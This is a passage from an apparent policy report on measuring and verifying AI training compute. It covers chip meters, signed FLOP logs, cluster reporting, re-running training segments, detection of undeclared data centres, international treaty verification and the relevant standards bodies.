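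The full 30 MB log is insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange, as Petrie and Aarne say, but it would delay small messages. A fast network card needs about 0.3 milliseconds to send 30 MB, so attaching the log to a thousand small messages would take about 0.3 seconds. Engineers could reduce this delay by sending only the entries that have changed, or by combining groups of chips into one entry, provided that no chip belongs to two groups.

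The log records everything that could have influenced a result, which doesn't exactly match any of the legal definitions. It includes tests that ran on the same chips in the same session, even purely diagnostic ones. But it leaves out a chip that generated only bad synthetic data and never sent any of it on, although the European Commission counts discarded samples. The log handles modified models better, because a developer could export a finished model with its signed log, and a company that trained the model further would add to that log instead of starting from zero.

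The scheme provides a way to combine counts but not to obtain them. An interlock monitors only the data that enters and leaves an accelerator, so counting the arithmetic inside still requires a secure meter on the chip or an estimate from the program code or power consumption.

### Reporting how chips are networked

Regulators also need to know which chips worked together, because a developer's claim could be false even if each chip's count is accurate. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80 per cent of a data centre for inference and 20 per cent for training, but is using all of it for one training run.

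Cluster management software already shows operators how their chips are connected, but operators could alter its output. Individual chips and switches are easier to protect from tampering, but each can detect only its immediate neighbours, so a regulator would have to combine many partial lists to map the whole cluster. The overlap between lists would help reveal a chip whose own report is missing, because it would still appear in its neighbours' lists.

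Encryption can make the lists more reliable. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator declares in advance which chips will communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it has to reach. It then creates a key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to those chips, so chips outside the declared network can't read the traffic. The lookup can use a local table or an outside authority that records every cluster before the cluster starts work. The authority would learn more, but the operator would depend on it to start a job.

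Such a list would also help with the US rule on remote access, which counts the chips in linked data centres together. Exporters currently have to ask the operator whether two sites are linked.

Large clusters change constantly as chips fail, so the declaration needs frequent updates. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised devices could pass results between clusters that appear separate.

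### How ready is the technology?

Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each one's readiness on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is easier to build than a secure one.

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
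| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, attestation with existing commercial features |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches in the chip |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several governments |

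The mechanisms most needed for a treaty are also the least mature. Ansari names six as the core of a treaty: metering, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain. The first four still need research and development. But inspectors could visit data centres now, and governments already restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment, so a treaty could begin before all six are ready.

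The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and some are questionable. Ansari rates workload attestation as deployable or near-term when discussing domestic regulation, but elsewhere as requiring research. One reason for the lower rating was that confidential computing worked on only one GPU at a time. Asad and Grunseid have since measured it on eight B200s with encrypted links between them, but not across several servers, and any large training run would need several.

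The paper by O'Gara and colleagues is narrower in scope but more technically detailed. It grew out of an August 2024 workshop with hardware security researchers and examines four mechanisms: verifiable reports on training and inference, cluster reports, location checks, and licences that a chip needs to run. It gives no ratings, but its long lists of open questions support Ansari's view that metering is immature. Both papers stress that today's security features mostly protect a chip's user from outsiders, whereas a compute report must be trustworthy even if the user is the attacker.

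Proposals differ on how much the chip needs. Ansari gives a major role in verification to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas where a chip can run whole programs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a small cryptographic module and a secure meter might be enough. For compute totals, the smaller design seems better because the regulator only needs a signed number, and a simple component is easier to check for flaws.

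### Physical tampering

The owner of a chip can spend years trying to tamper with it in private. Gu and colleagues list sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the circuits, as outside the scope of Nvidia's confidential computing.

Ansari replies that a meter doesn't have to be impossible to break. Most companies would try only software attacks, which signed firmware can largely prevent. A government with a specialised laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but probably not thousands of them. Each chip also has its own key, so an attacker who extracts one key can't sign reports for other chips. For reports on past work, it may therefore be enough that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find.

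This argument is convincing for separate meters but weaker for the FLOP log. A single compromised interlock could shorten the log attached to data passing through it, which would hide the work of many uncompromised chips. An auditor would have to compare that interlock's log with those of neighbouring interlocks, which would still show what the neighbours had sent.

Enclosures that reveal or react to tampering already exist for small cryptographic devices. According to Petrie and Aarne, in 2025 IBM and Private Machines sold four products with the highest physical security rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Some designs erase their keys when a sensor detects a breach. Others derive the key from the electrical properties of the enclosure, so damage to the enclosure destroys the key. AI chips are harder to enclose because air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to cool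 them, and a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

Sensors can also raise false alarms. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. At that rate, alarms that only triggered an inspection would be a nuisance, but alarms that destroyed the chip would be very expensive.

Seals don't help if someone alters the design before manufacture, which could affect every chip of that type. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also consider using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the result that at least two of them produce.

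### New weaknesses and remote disabling

Like location checks, a meter adds firmware that could contain a security flaw. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, one of the best-known trusted execution environments. Buyers may also suspect that a flaw is deliberate. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely used.

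A narrow design answers much of this objection. The meter could give its signed total to the chip's owner, who would pass it to the regulator, so the chip would never have to contact any outside party. Publishing the meter's design would let buyers confirm that it releases nothing else. Petrie and Aarne would also require several parties to sign each firmware update, so that no single government or company could change the rules for chips already in use.

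Remote disabling is the more serious political concern, and a meter makes it easier to introduce. Under the licensing schemes that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip must obtain a new licence after a set amount of work. In one version that Ansari cites, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Such a scheme needs the same secure meter as a compute report, so countries that import chips could reasonably fear that a reporting requirement would later become a licence requirement.

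Ansari discusses sharing the power to disable chips among several governments, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. A reporting standard can avoid the issue by forbidding any connection that would let the meter slow or stop the chip. Adding a licence later would then require new hardware instead of a firmware update. However, the meter could only show that a developer had exceeded a limit, not prevent it.

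### Cost

The circuits for a meter would be cheap, but encrypting the traffic between chips reduces their performance. Petrie and Aarne calculate that the arithmetic for encrypting all traffic on the H100's links to other GPUs would take about 3 per cent of its computing power. In practice, chips also have to wait for encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference but 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs. At that rate, a 90-day training run would take 10 to 13 days longer.

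Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent only with strong political support. Full confidential computing is therefore too expensive for routine reports on training. But a meter only has to prevent changes to the counts and logs, not keep the developer's data secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest that random checks could prevent such changes at a small fraction of the cost.

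### Chips already in use

New circuits can't be added to old chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to include the circuits in all leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari warns that chip production may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to require a meter in every chip.

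Some measures could start sooner. The H100 and later data-centre chips already have identity keys, and Nvidia could in principle sign new firmware that protects the existing counters. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software that uses the keys in CPUs and GPUs to sign a record of the programs and data in a training run. Such a record is hard to forge, but the owner can run other work without the software, so a regulator would still have to check the recorded hours against the cluster's capacity.

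Operators could also swap the network cards that connect servers for versions that act as interlocks. This would require no change to the accelerator, and some large cloud companies already design their own cards. A network card can't monitor traffic that stays within a rack, where up to 72 GPUs may have direct links to one another. That gap is tolerable for rules about the largest models, since 72 B200s at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would need almost five years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

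## How can a reported training run be checked?

Regulators can start checking reports before chips have secure meters. Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer could break the rules: understating the computation used in a reported training run, and not reporting a run at all. The regulator can test the figures in a report and question the company that filed it, but has only indirect signs of an unreported run, such as chips that nobody can account for or a building that uses a suspicious amount of electricity.

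### Comparing estimates, bills and power records

The least intrusive check is to compare the hardware and architecture estimates in the developer's own report. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation, though they put the difference between honest estimates at up to a factor of two. A developer that falsified only one estimate could therefore understate it by a factor of nine and still pass. It would be better to ask for an explanation at a factor of two or three and open a formal investigation at ten.

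A developer that falsifies all its figures consistently will pass the check whatever margin of error the regulator allows, so the regulator also needs evidence from someone else, such as a cloud company's billing records. If a customer had tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for weeks, it was probably training a large model. For example, 20,000 H100s rented for 60 days could have performed about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. If the customer reported a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have to explain how it used the other 80 per cent of that computing capacity.

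Such records give only an upper limit on a training run's compute, because the customer may have used some of the time for inference or experiments. They are also less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. The European Union may also have no power over the operators of the data centres outside Europe, which make up about 75 per cent of the total. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them. The records would confirm that a developer had enough chips for the run it reported, but would not rule out that it had others.

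A reported run can also be checked against the data centre's electricity records. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 6.3 million chip-hours, or roughly 6,300 megawatt-hours at one kilowatt per chip. If the data centre used 20,000 megawatt-hours during the run, about two thirds of the electricity went to something other than the reported run.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much an inspector can learn from an untampered power meter. The meter shows only the total power draw, while the operator controls the number formats, clock speeds and even the values in the calculation, all of which can affect the energy per operation. If the declared work needed 20 per cent less energy than the inspector assumed, the operator could use the difference for other work without changing the reading. The reading also doesn't establish that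 the declared work ran at all. The paper assumes that it did and leaves the proof to other methods.

Measuring the current flowing into each GPU could help check a reported training run, and it gives a more detailed signal than a building's electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this approach and cites a public dataset of recordings from H200 GPUs that includes training hidden within workloads declared as inference.

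### Inferring compute from capability

A regulator could also compare a model's performance with its declared compute, since anyone who can use a model can test it. Scaling laws link compute to a model's loss (its error on unseen text), and loss helps predict benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest using those scores to estimate the compute.

Estimating a training run's compute from the model's loss would be very imprecise, because loss changes slowly with compute. Suppose loss falls by 10 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute. If the regulator's estimate of the loss is 5 per cent too low, its estimate of the compute will be about three times the true figure. Better training data or distillation from a stronger model can also produce high scores with little compute. A surprisingly capable model is therefore a reason to ask for records, but not evidence that the developer lied.

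### Re-running samples of the training

The most revealing check is to repeat part of the run. It builds on proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle disputes about who trained a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea to checking compliance with rules on large training runs.

During training, the developer keeps a transcript with the settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains the earlier one in each pair on the recorded data, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. If the developer invented the checkpoints or used different data, the two should not match.

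Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, but checking a sample is enough to catch substantial cheating. If a developer falsified 5 per cent of the segments between checkpoints, checking 60 segments at random would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, divided into 1,000 segments, checking 60 would take 1,000 H100s about 67 days at 40 per cent utilisation. With 10,000 segments, it would take less than a week. More segments require more storage, however. Each checkpoint takes up about five terabytes, because it has to include the running averages that the training software uses, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill about 50,000 terabytes.

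Re-running a segment of training confirms how many tokens the model processed, and therefore how much computation the segment needed. It can't show how much computation went into generating the synthetic data among those tokens, or into a teacher model. The regulator would still need bills or logs for those parts of the cumulative total.

Proof of learning has to stop an outsider from claiming someone else's model, while Shavit's version has to stop the developer itself from falsifying the record of its own training run. The developer knows the run's true history and may be willing to spend more on a false transcript than it spent on training. Shavit suggests requiring the developer to start from random parameters generated by a known formula, so that it can't report one long run as several short ones. The developer would also record a hash of its data and settings before training, when it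 doesn't yet know what parameters the run will produce. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

Developers won't want to hand over their data and parameters, so Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer would first give the inspector only hashes of the transcript, then load the real files into the cluster. The cluster would check the files against the hashes and report whether the tests succeeded. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a calculation without revealing its inputs, would make this cluster unnecessary, but they are far too slow for large training runs. Shavit presents the scheme as a design with unsolved problems.

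### Experiments with training transcripts

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested parts of this approach in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints from Pythia models with up to a billion parameters.

Their main discovery was a cheap way to test every segment without re-running it. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure it as:

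memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

If the developer used the declared data for a segment, the model's memorisation of that data should jump at the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues could detect the jump by testing only 1 per cent of the data. They estimate that their new tests use 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, excluding any segments the inspector re-runs.

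The tests exposed transcripts that joined two different runs, checkpoints that the researchers had calculated instead of trained, and segments trained without some of the declared data. Memorisation tests can't find secret extra data, because the inspector doesn't know what to test. But when the researchers added 50 per cent more text to one segment, the parameters changed by a suspicious amount, and re-running the segment confirmed that something was wrong. The same happened with only 5 per cent more data when the added data was computer code instead of ordinary web text.

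Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions in a few segments would go undetected. This is a serious weakness when checking for copyrighted text or a hidden backdoor, but a much smaller one when checking compute reports. An extra 50 per cent in one of 18 segments raises the total by less than 3 per cent, well within the European Commission's 30 per cent margin. A developer would have to falsify many segments to hide a large share of its computation, and a random sample would probably include at least one of them.

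To make false transcripts harder to construct, Choi and colleagues derive the starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in the data then changes both. This works only if the dataset exists before training, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data as it learns. They also haven't shown that their tests work on the largest models. Their GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. Memorisation was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training.

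### How exactly can a run be repeated?

Even an honest developer's run may not repeat exactly, because computers round the result of each addition and the total can therefore depend on the order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the chip adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Different GPUs add long lists of numbers in different orders, so a correct calculation may fail an exact comparison, as Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hawkeye*.

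The method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* avoids this problem by accepting small differences. The inspector first has to find out how much honest repetitions of a run differ, and a cheat can escape detection by staying within the margin the inspector allows. Requiring an exact match would remove the margin, and in 2026 researchers made considerable progress towards making exact matches possible.

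In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report a complete pre-training run that others can repeat to the last bit. They work for Gensyn, which develops the software this requires. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on about 400 billion tokens. The software fixes the order of every addition, the order of the data and the way chips combine their results. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat a step on different hardware, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and compare the hashes.

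This accuracy made training about five times slower, so a 90-day run would take about 450 days on the same chips. Utilisation on 48 H100s was only about 5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for ordinary software on the same servers. On a single server, training was 6.8 times slower. The slowdown was smaller across several servers mainly because the slow network between them slowed the ordinary software more, so there is no reason to expect it to keep shrinking on a large cluster.

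The run also shows why regulators need the utilisation figure. It took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by the architecture method. An official who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 50 per cent utilisation would get 5.7 × 10^22, about 14 times as much. The developer, though unusually open, would then have failed the tenfold test that Erben and colleagues propose.

Repeating a calculation takes far fewer resources if the inspector has the same type of chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that ordinary inference software on Nvidia GPUs usually gives identical results if five things stay the same: the chip model, the model's parameters, the way the model is divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Most of these rarely change, so the operator has to log little more than the batch size. The exceptions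 were a few programs in which parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya also wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia GPUs round numbers. In a test on one part of a small language model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. An inspector could therefore check a sample of the work without owning the operator's chips. Checking 3,200 randomly chosen text sequences would give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1 per cent of all its sequences.

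Exact results can even reveal some undeclared work. If an operator secretly adds requests to a batch, the rounding in the declared answers may change. But Cankaya found that batch size no longer made a difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

These results cover only inference. Another project, *EigenAI* (2026), claims exact inference with a negligible loss of speed, but that is its developers' own assessment. Training is harder to reproduce because the backward pass often uses programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek already uses alternatives with a fixed order. The most practical approach for a regulator would probably be to require a fixed order and keep a small cluster of the same chips for re-running segments. Being able to repeat a run on any kind of hardware is useful for public audits, but hardly worth a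 fivefold slowdown for a confidential one.

### Looking for undeclared runs

A regulator looking for an unreported run has to start with the places where it could have happened. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten calculate how complete such a map might be. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as the H100 could perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month if someone brought them together.

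Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. The test assumed that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they consider the larger ones difficult to conceal.

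Electricity use has the same limitation. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which investigators could examine one by one, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories use similar amounts of power. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use that much power. Employees who report violations may be more useful than sensors at this scale, but a small site also has fewer employees who could report it.

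Once inspectors know about a site, they can look for undeclared work inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves the data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. An inspector could then re-run a sample of that work.

Shavit would also have each chip save evidence of its own activity. At random times, on average every ten days, the firmware would record a hash of the model parameters in the chip's memory. An inspector who later examined the chip could ask the owner for the training transcript behind each hash. The times must be random, or the owner could replace the parameters just before each recording.

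The inspector needs to examine only a sample of the chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP requires at least 3,800 H100s if it takes 30 days. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, there is about a 3.6 per cent chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and recorded a hash. Inspecting 63 chips a month would give a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence. This assumes the chips run at peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would need more chips, so about 25 inspections would be enough.

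Hashes from the part of a run that is within the compute limit are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit's calculation covers only runs that reach twice the limit. To enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to search for runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about twice as many inspections.

Shavit estimated in 2023 that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Covering 20 million chips would take roughly twice as many inspectors, which still seems affordable for an international agency. The technical problems are harder. Nobody has a simple way to distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so Shavit's scheme would have to exempt some chips from recording.

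### Methods that researchers have tested

The table separates methods with published tests from those that have only been proposed. None of the tests involved a frontier model developer who was trying to cheat.

| Method | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two compute estimates | Usable now | Comparison of 23 models |
| Cloud and electricity records | Usable now, as rough limits | Companies already collect the data for billing |
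| Inferring compute from capability | Proposal | Based on published scaling laws |
| Approximate re-running of training | Tested at small scale | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
| Exact re-running of training | Tested at small scale | OPEN-1B, about 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Exact re-running of inference | Tested | Several models on Nvidia GPUs |
| Satellite search | Tested above 10 megawatts | One study, without deliberate concealment |
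| Hashes of all network traffic | Proposal | Design from 2026 |
| Random hashes of model parameters | Proposal | Design from 2023 |

### Verifying an international agreement

Governments that don't trust each other need stronger evidence than a domestic regulator, which can search offices and punish false statements. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines whether governments could get such evidence. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

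Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could already verify some agreements, such as those to pool resources for a shared project. Rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme would install specialised verification equipment in data centres and build a separate data centre that all sides had checked, where they could test confidential records. This separate data centre resembles Shavit's trusted cluster. Harack and colleagues are much less optimistic about verifying agreements on AI in weapons, since armies are unlikely to let rivals inspect it.

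"Five years of serious effort" is a judgement about what engineers could achieve, and nobody has yet built the whole system. The estimate also depends on governments paying for the equipment before an agreement requires it. The conclusion is still useful because it replaces a general doubt about verification with a list of things to build.

The July 2026 comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten covers eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. Four set limits on training compute. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 10^25. Aguirre's proposal sets the limit at 10^27, as does a separate one by Miotti and colleagues. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would take to reach each limit at 40 per cent utilisation.

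| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach the ban | Time for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 29 days | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | 293 days | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 80 years | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 80 years | 8 years |

The strictest limit is about a fortieth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A site too small for satellites to identify reliably could use that much in a month, so enforcing a ban at that level would require knowing where almost every chip was. A ban at 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce, but it would permit training runs up to 26 times the size of Llama's.

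Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as limits get lower. Inspectors can watch a known data centre whatever the limit, and governments can track new chips from the few factories that make them. If that tracking worked, the search for hidden sites would mainly be for chips made before the agreement began.

Two of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s, which is about 10,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. That is close to the size of the smallest site that satellites reliably find. Their licensing requirement starts at 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. Satellites can't reliably find clusters that small, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, chip registries and informants.

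## How does such a standard come into general use?

Someone has to write the specification, and companies then need a reason to follow it. Several organisations already publish standards on AI hardware and on the energy that training uses. None of the formal standards described below sets out how to count a model's cumulative training compute.

### Formal standards bodies

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42. Experts in a working group draft a text, then national standards bodies comment and vote on it. SC 42's working group 5 covers the "computational characteristics" of AI systems, so it would be the obvious group to write a compute standard.

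SC 42 has already published *Overview of machine learning computing devices* (ISO/IEC, 2024), which surveys the number formats, memory, links and other features that affect a chip's performance. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. Its vocabulary would be useful for a data sheet, but it doesn't specify which figures a manufacturer should state.

The subcommittee's newer document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization*, explains how to train faster or on fewer chips, for example by dividing the work well and recovering quickly from failures. It has no clause on counting or reporting the computation. National bodies voted on the final draft between 26 February and 23 April 2026, and it then moved to publication. A third document, ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025), lists possible metrics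 for workload, resource use and carbon.

IEEE, an international association of engineers, has published a standard that gives formal methods for benchmarking AI servers and clusters (IEEE, 2022). It also has several unfinished projects in this area. Of these, the *Standard for Measurement of Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Systems* comes closest to reporting on training runs. It would harmonise measurements of "compute intensity", such as energy use, and separate AI work in a data centre from everything else, which a regulator would also need to do to check a training run against an electricity bill.

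IEEE's *Standard for Assessment Method for Carbon Emission Measurement*, a project approved in September 2025, will define which activities count toward a model's training emissions. Its working group will therefore have to decide how to treat failed runs and synthetic data, which a compute standard would also have to cover. Using the same rules in both standards would save work. IEEE's *Standard for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Accelerator Instruction Set Architecture (ISA)*, begun in March 2026, is less relevant because it focuses on chips for factories and small devices.

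The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, works on AI hardware as well as telecommunications. ITU's *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark* lists a 2020 benchmark for neural-network processors, a 2022 benchmark for the computing power of AI systems, and 2025 documents on energy efficiency, training large language models on GPU clusters, and links between accelerators. The 2022 benchmark includes an appendix on calculating "OPS", presumably operations per second, which measures speed rather than the total operations in a training run.

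In February 2026 ITU approved its *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems*, which cover a system's whole life cycle. The project's supporters included China Telecom, ZTE, Nokia and Orange, and ITU lists SC 42, IEEE and the European AI standards committee as partners. Chinese and European companies can evidently agree on how to measure AI's environmental effects. This is encouraging for a compute standard, although compute totals are more sensitive.

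A finished text can also move from one body to another. In *China’s Efforts in Performance Benchmarking for AI Server Systems*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, traces the history of the IEEE server benchmark. A Chinese industry association published it in 2019, IEEE followed in 2022, and a Chinese committee then began turning it into a national standard. A group that wants its method widely adopted therefore has good reason to write a complete draft before looking for a formal body.

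Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, jointly run the European committee, JTC 21. It adopts some of SC 42's standards and writes others to support the EU's AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) says these standards help organisations meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duty to report training compute comes from a different part of the Act, on general-purpose models, so completing JTC 21's present set of standards would not settle how to count that compute.

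### National institutes and industry groups

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, is trying to speed up the early stages of this process. Its staff collect suggestions, write a "zero draft", revise it after public comments, and submit it to a standards organisation. The first zero draft, on public documentation for AI systems, appeared in July 2026, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the comment deadline. NIST says the next revision may be the last. A documentation template would be a convenient place to add a field for compute, though public documents can't include the full confidential report.

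NIST's other recent work is mostly about testing. A January report (NIST, 2026) lists subjects on which people have urgently called for AI standards, including terminology, testing, security and training data, but not computing power. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) presents the centre's evaluations of what models can do. Expertise in testing models would help CAISI judge whether compute is still a good proxy for capability, but measuring compute is a different task.

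Industry groups can work faster because they don't need national delegations to agree. The Frontier Model Forum has a brief on counting compute, the Open Compute Project hosts the Caliptra root of trust, and MLCommons runs the MLPerf benchmarks. MLCommons (2025) presented MLPerf Power, which measures the energy efficiency of training and inference on systems ranging from tiny devices to data centres. A shared way of measuring energy would make the energy field in a training report more useful.

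The Green Software Foundation, another industry group, comes close to standardising FLOP as a unit for reports. Its carbon specification for AI extends an existing ISO standard and lets developers state emissions per FLOP of training. For example, a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP that emits 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emits 250 tonnes per 10^24 FLOP. If the developer also counts recomputed activations and so reports a third more operations, the figure falls to about 188 tonnes. Developers therefore have a reason to count more operations when they want to look efficient and fewer when they want to stay below a legal threshold. Using a single counting rule for both purposes would make it harder to skew the count in either direction.

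The work on each part of a complete standard has therefore reached a different stage.

| Part | Closest existing work | Who could finish it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip data sheet | SC 42's overview; IEEE, ITU and MLPerf benchmarks | SC 42, with MLCommons supplying measured performance |
| Counting method | European Commission's annex; Frontier Model Forum's brief | Regulators for what counts; NIST and SC 42 for the arithmetic |
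| Training report | EU's *Model Documentation Form*; NIST's documentation template | European Commission or NIST |
| Signed record of a chip's work | Existing attestation specifications; Caliptra | Open Compute Project and the Trusted Computing Group |

### What data-centre security standards leave out

Auditors already check data centres against detailed security standards. Compute reporting could be added to these audits, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) shows why this would take some work. It examines how well widely used standards, including NIST's main catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53), ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, fit a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concludes that many of the controls still apply but that the standards were not designed for AI training.

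One gap in the standards is that they don't define model weights, checkpoints or training runs as distinct assets that need protection. An auditor could therefore confirm that a data centre keeps good logs without asking which entries belong to which run, and a regulator would need that information.

Another gap is that conventional security monitors data entering and leaving a building, while most traffic in a training cluster passes between accelerators. The fast links between them have no points where an operator can inspect or block data, and ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume. Without inspection points, it is also hard to confirm how many chips worked on one model.

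The systems that manage the cluster are a further weakness. They assign jobs, update firmware and control the servers remotely, so an intruder who takes over one of them may be able to reach the whole cluster. They also produce the job logs used for compute reports, and anyone who controls them could alter those logs.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends keeping the existing standards and adding an "overlay", a document that adjusts a general set of controls to a particular setting. NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, are already writing overlays for AI. An overlay also looks like the quickest way to protect the records behind a compute report. SP 800-53 contains controls for audit logs, and an overlay could specify that the logs must record the chips and the start and end times of every training run. The overlay wouldn't settle how to count the FLOP, but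 it would give auditors reliable figures to start from.

### Reference in law

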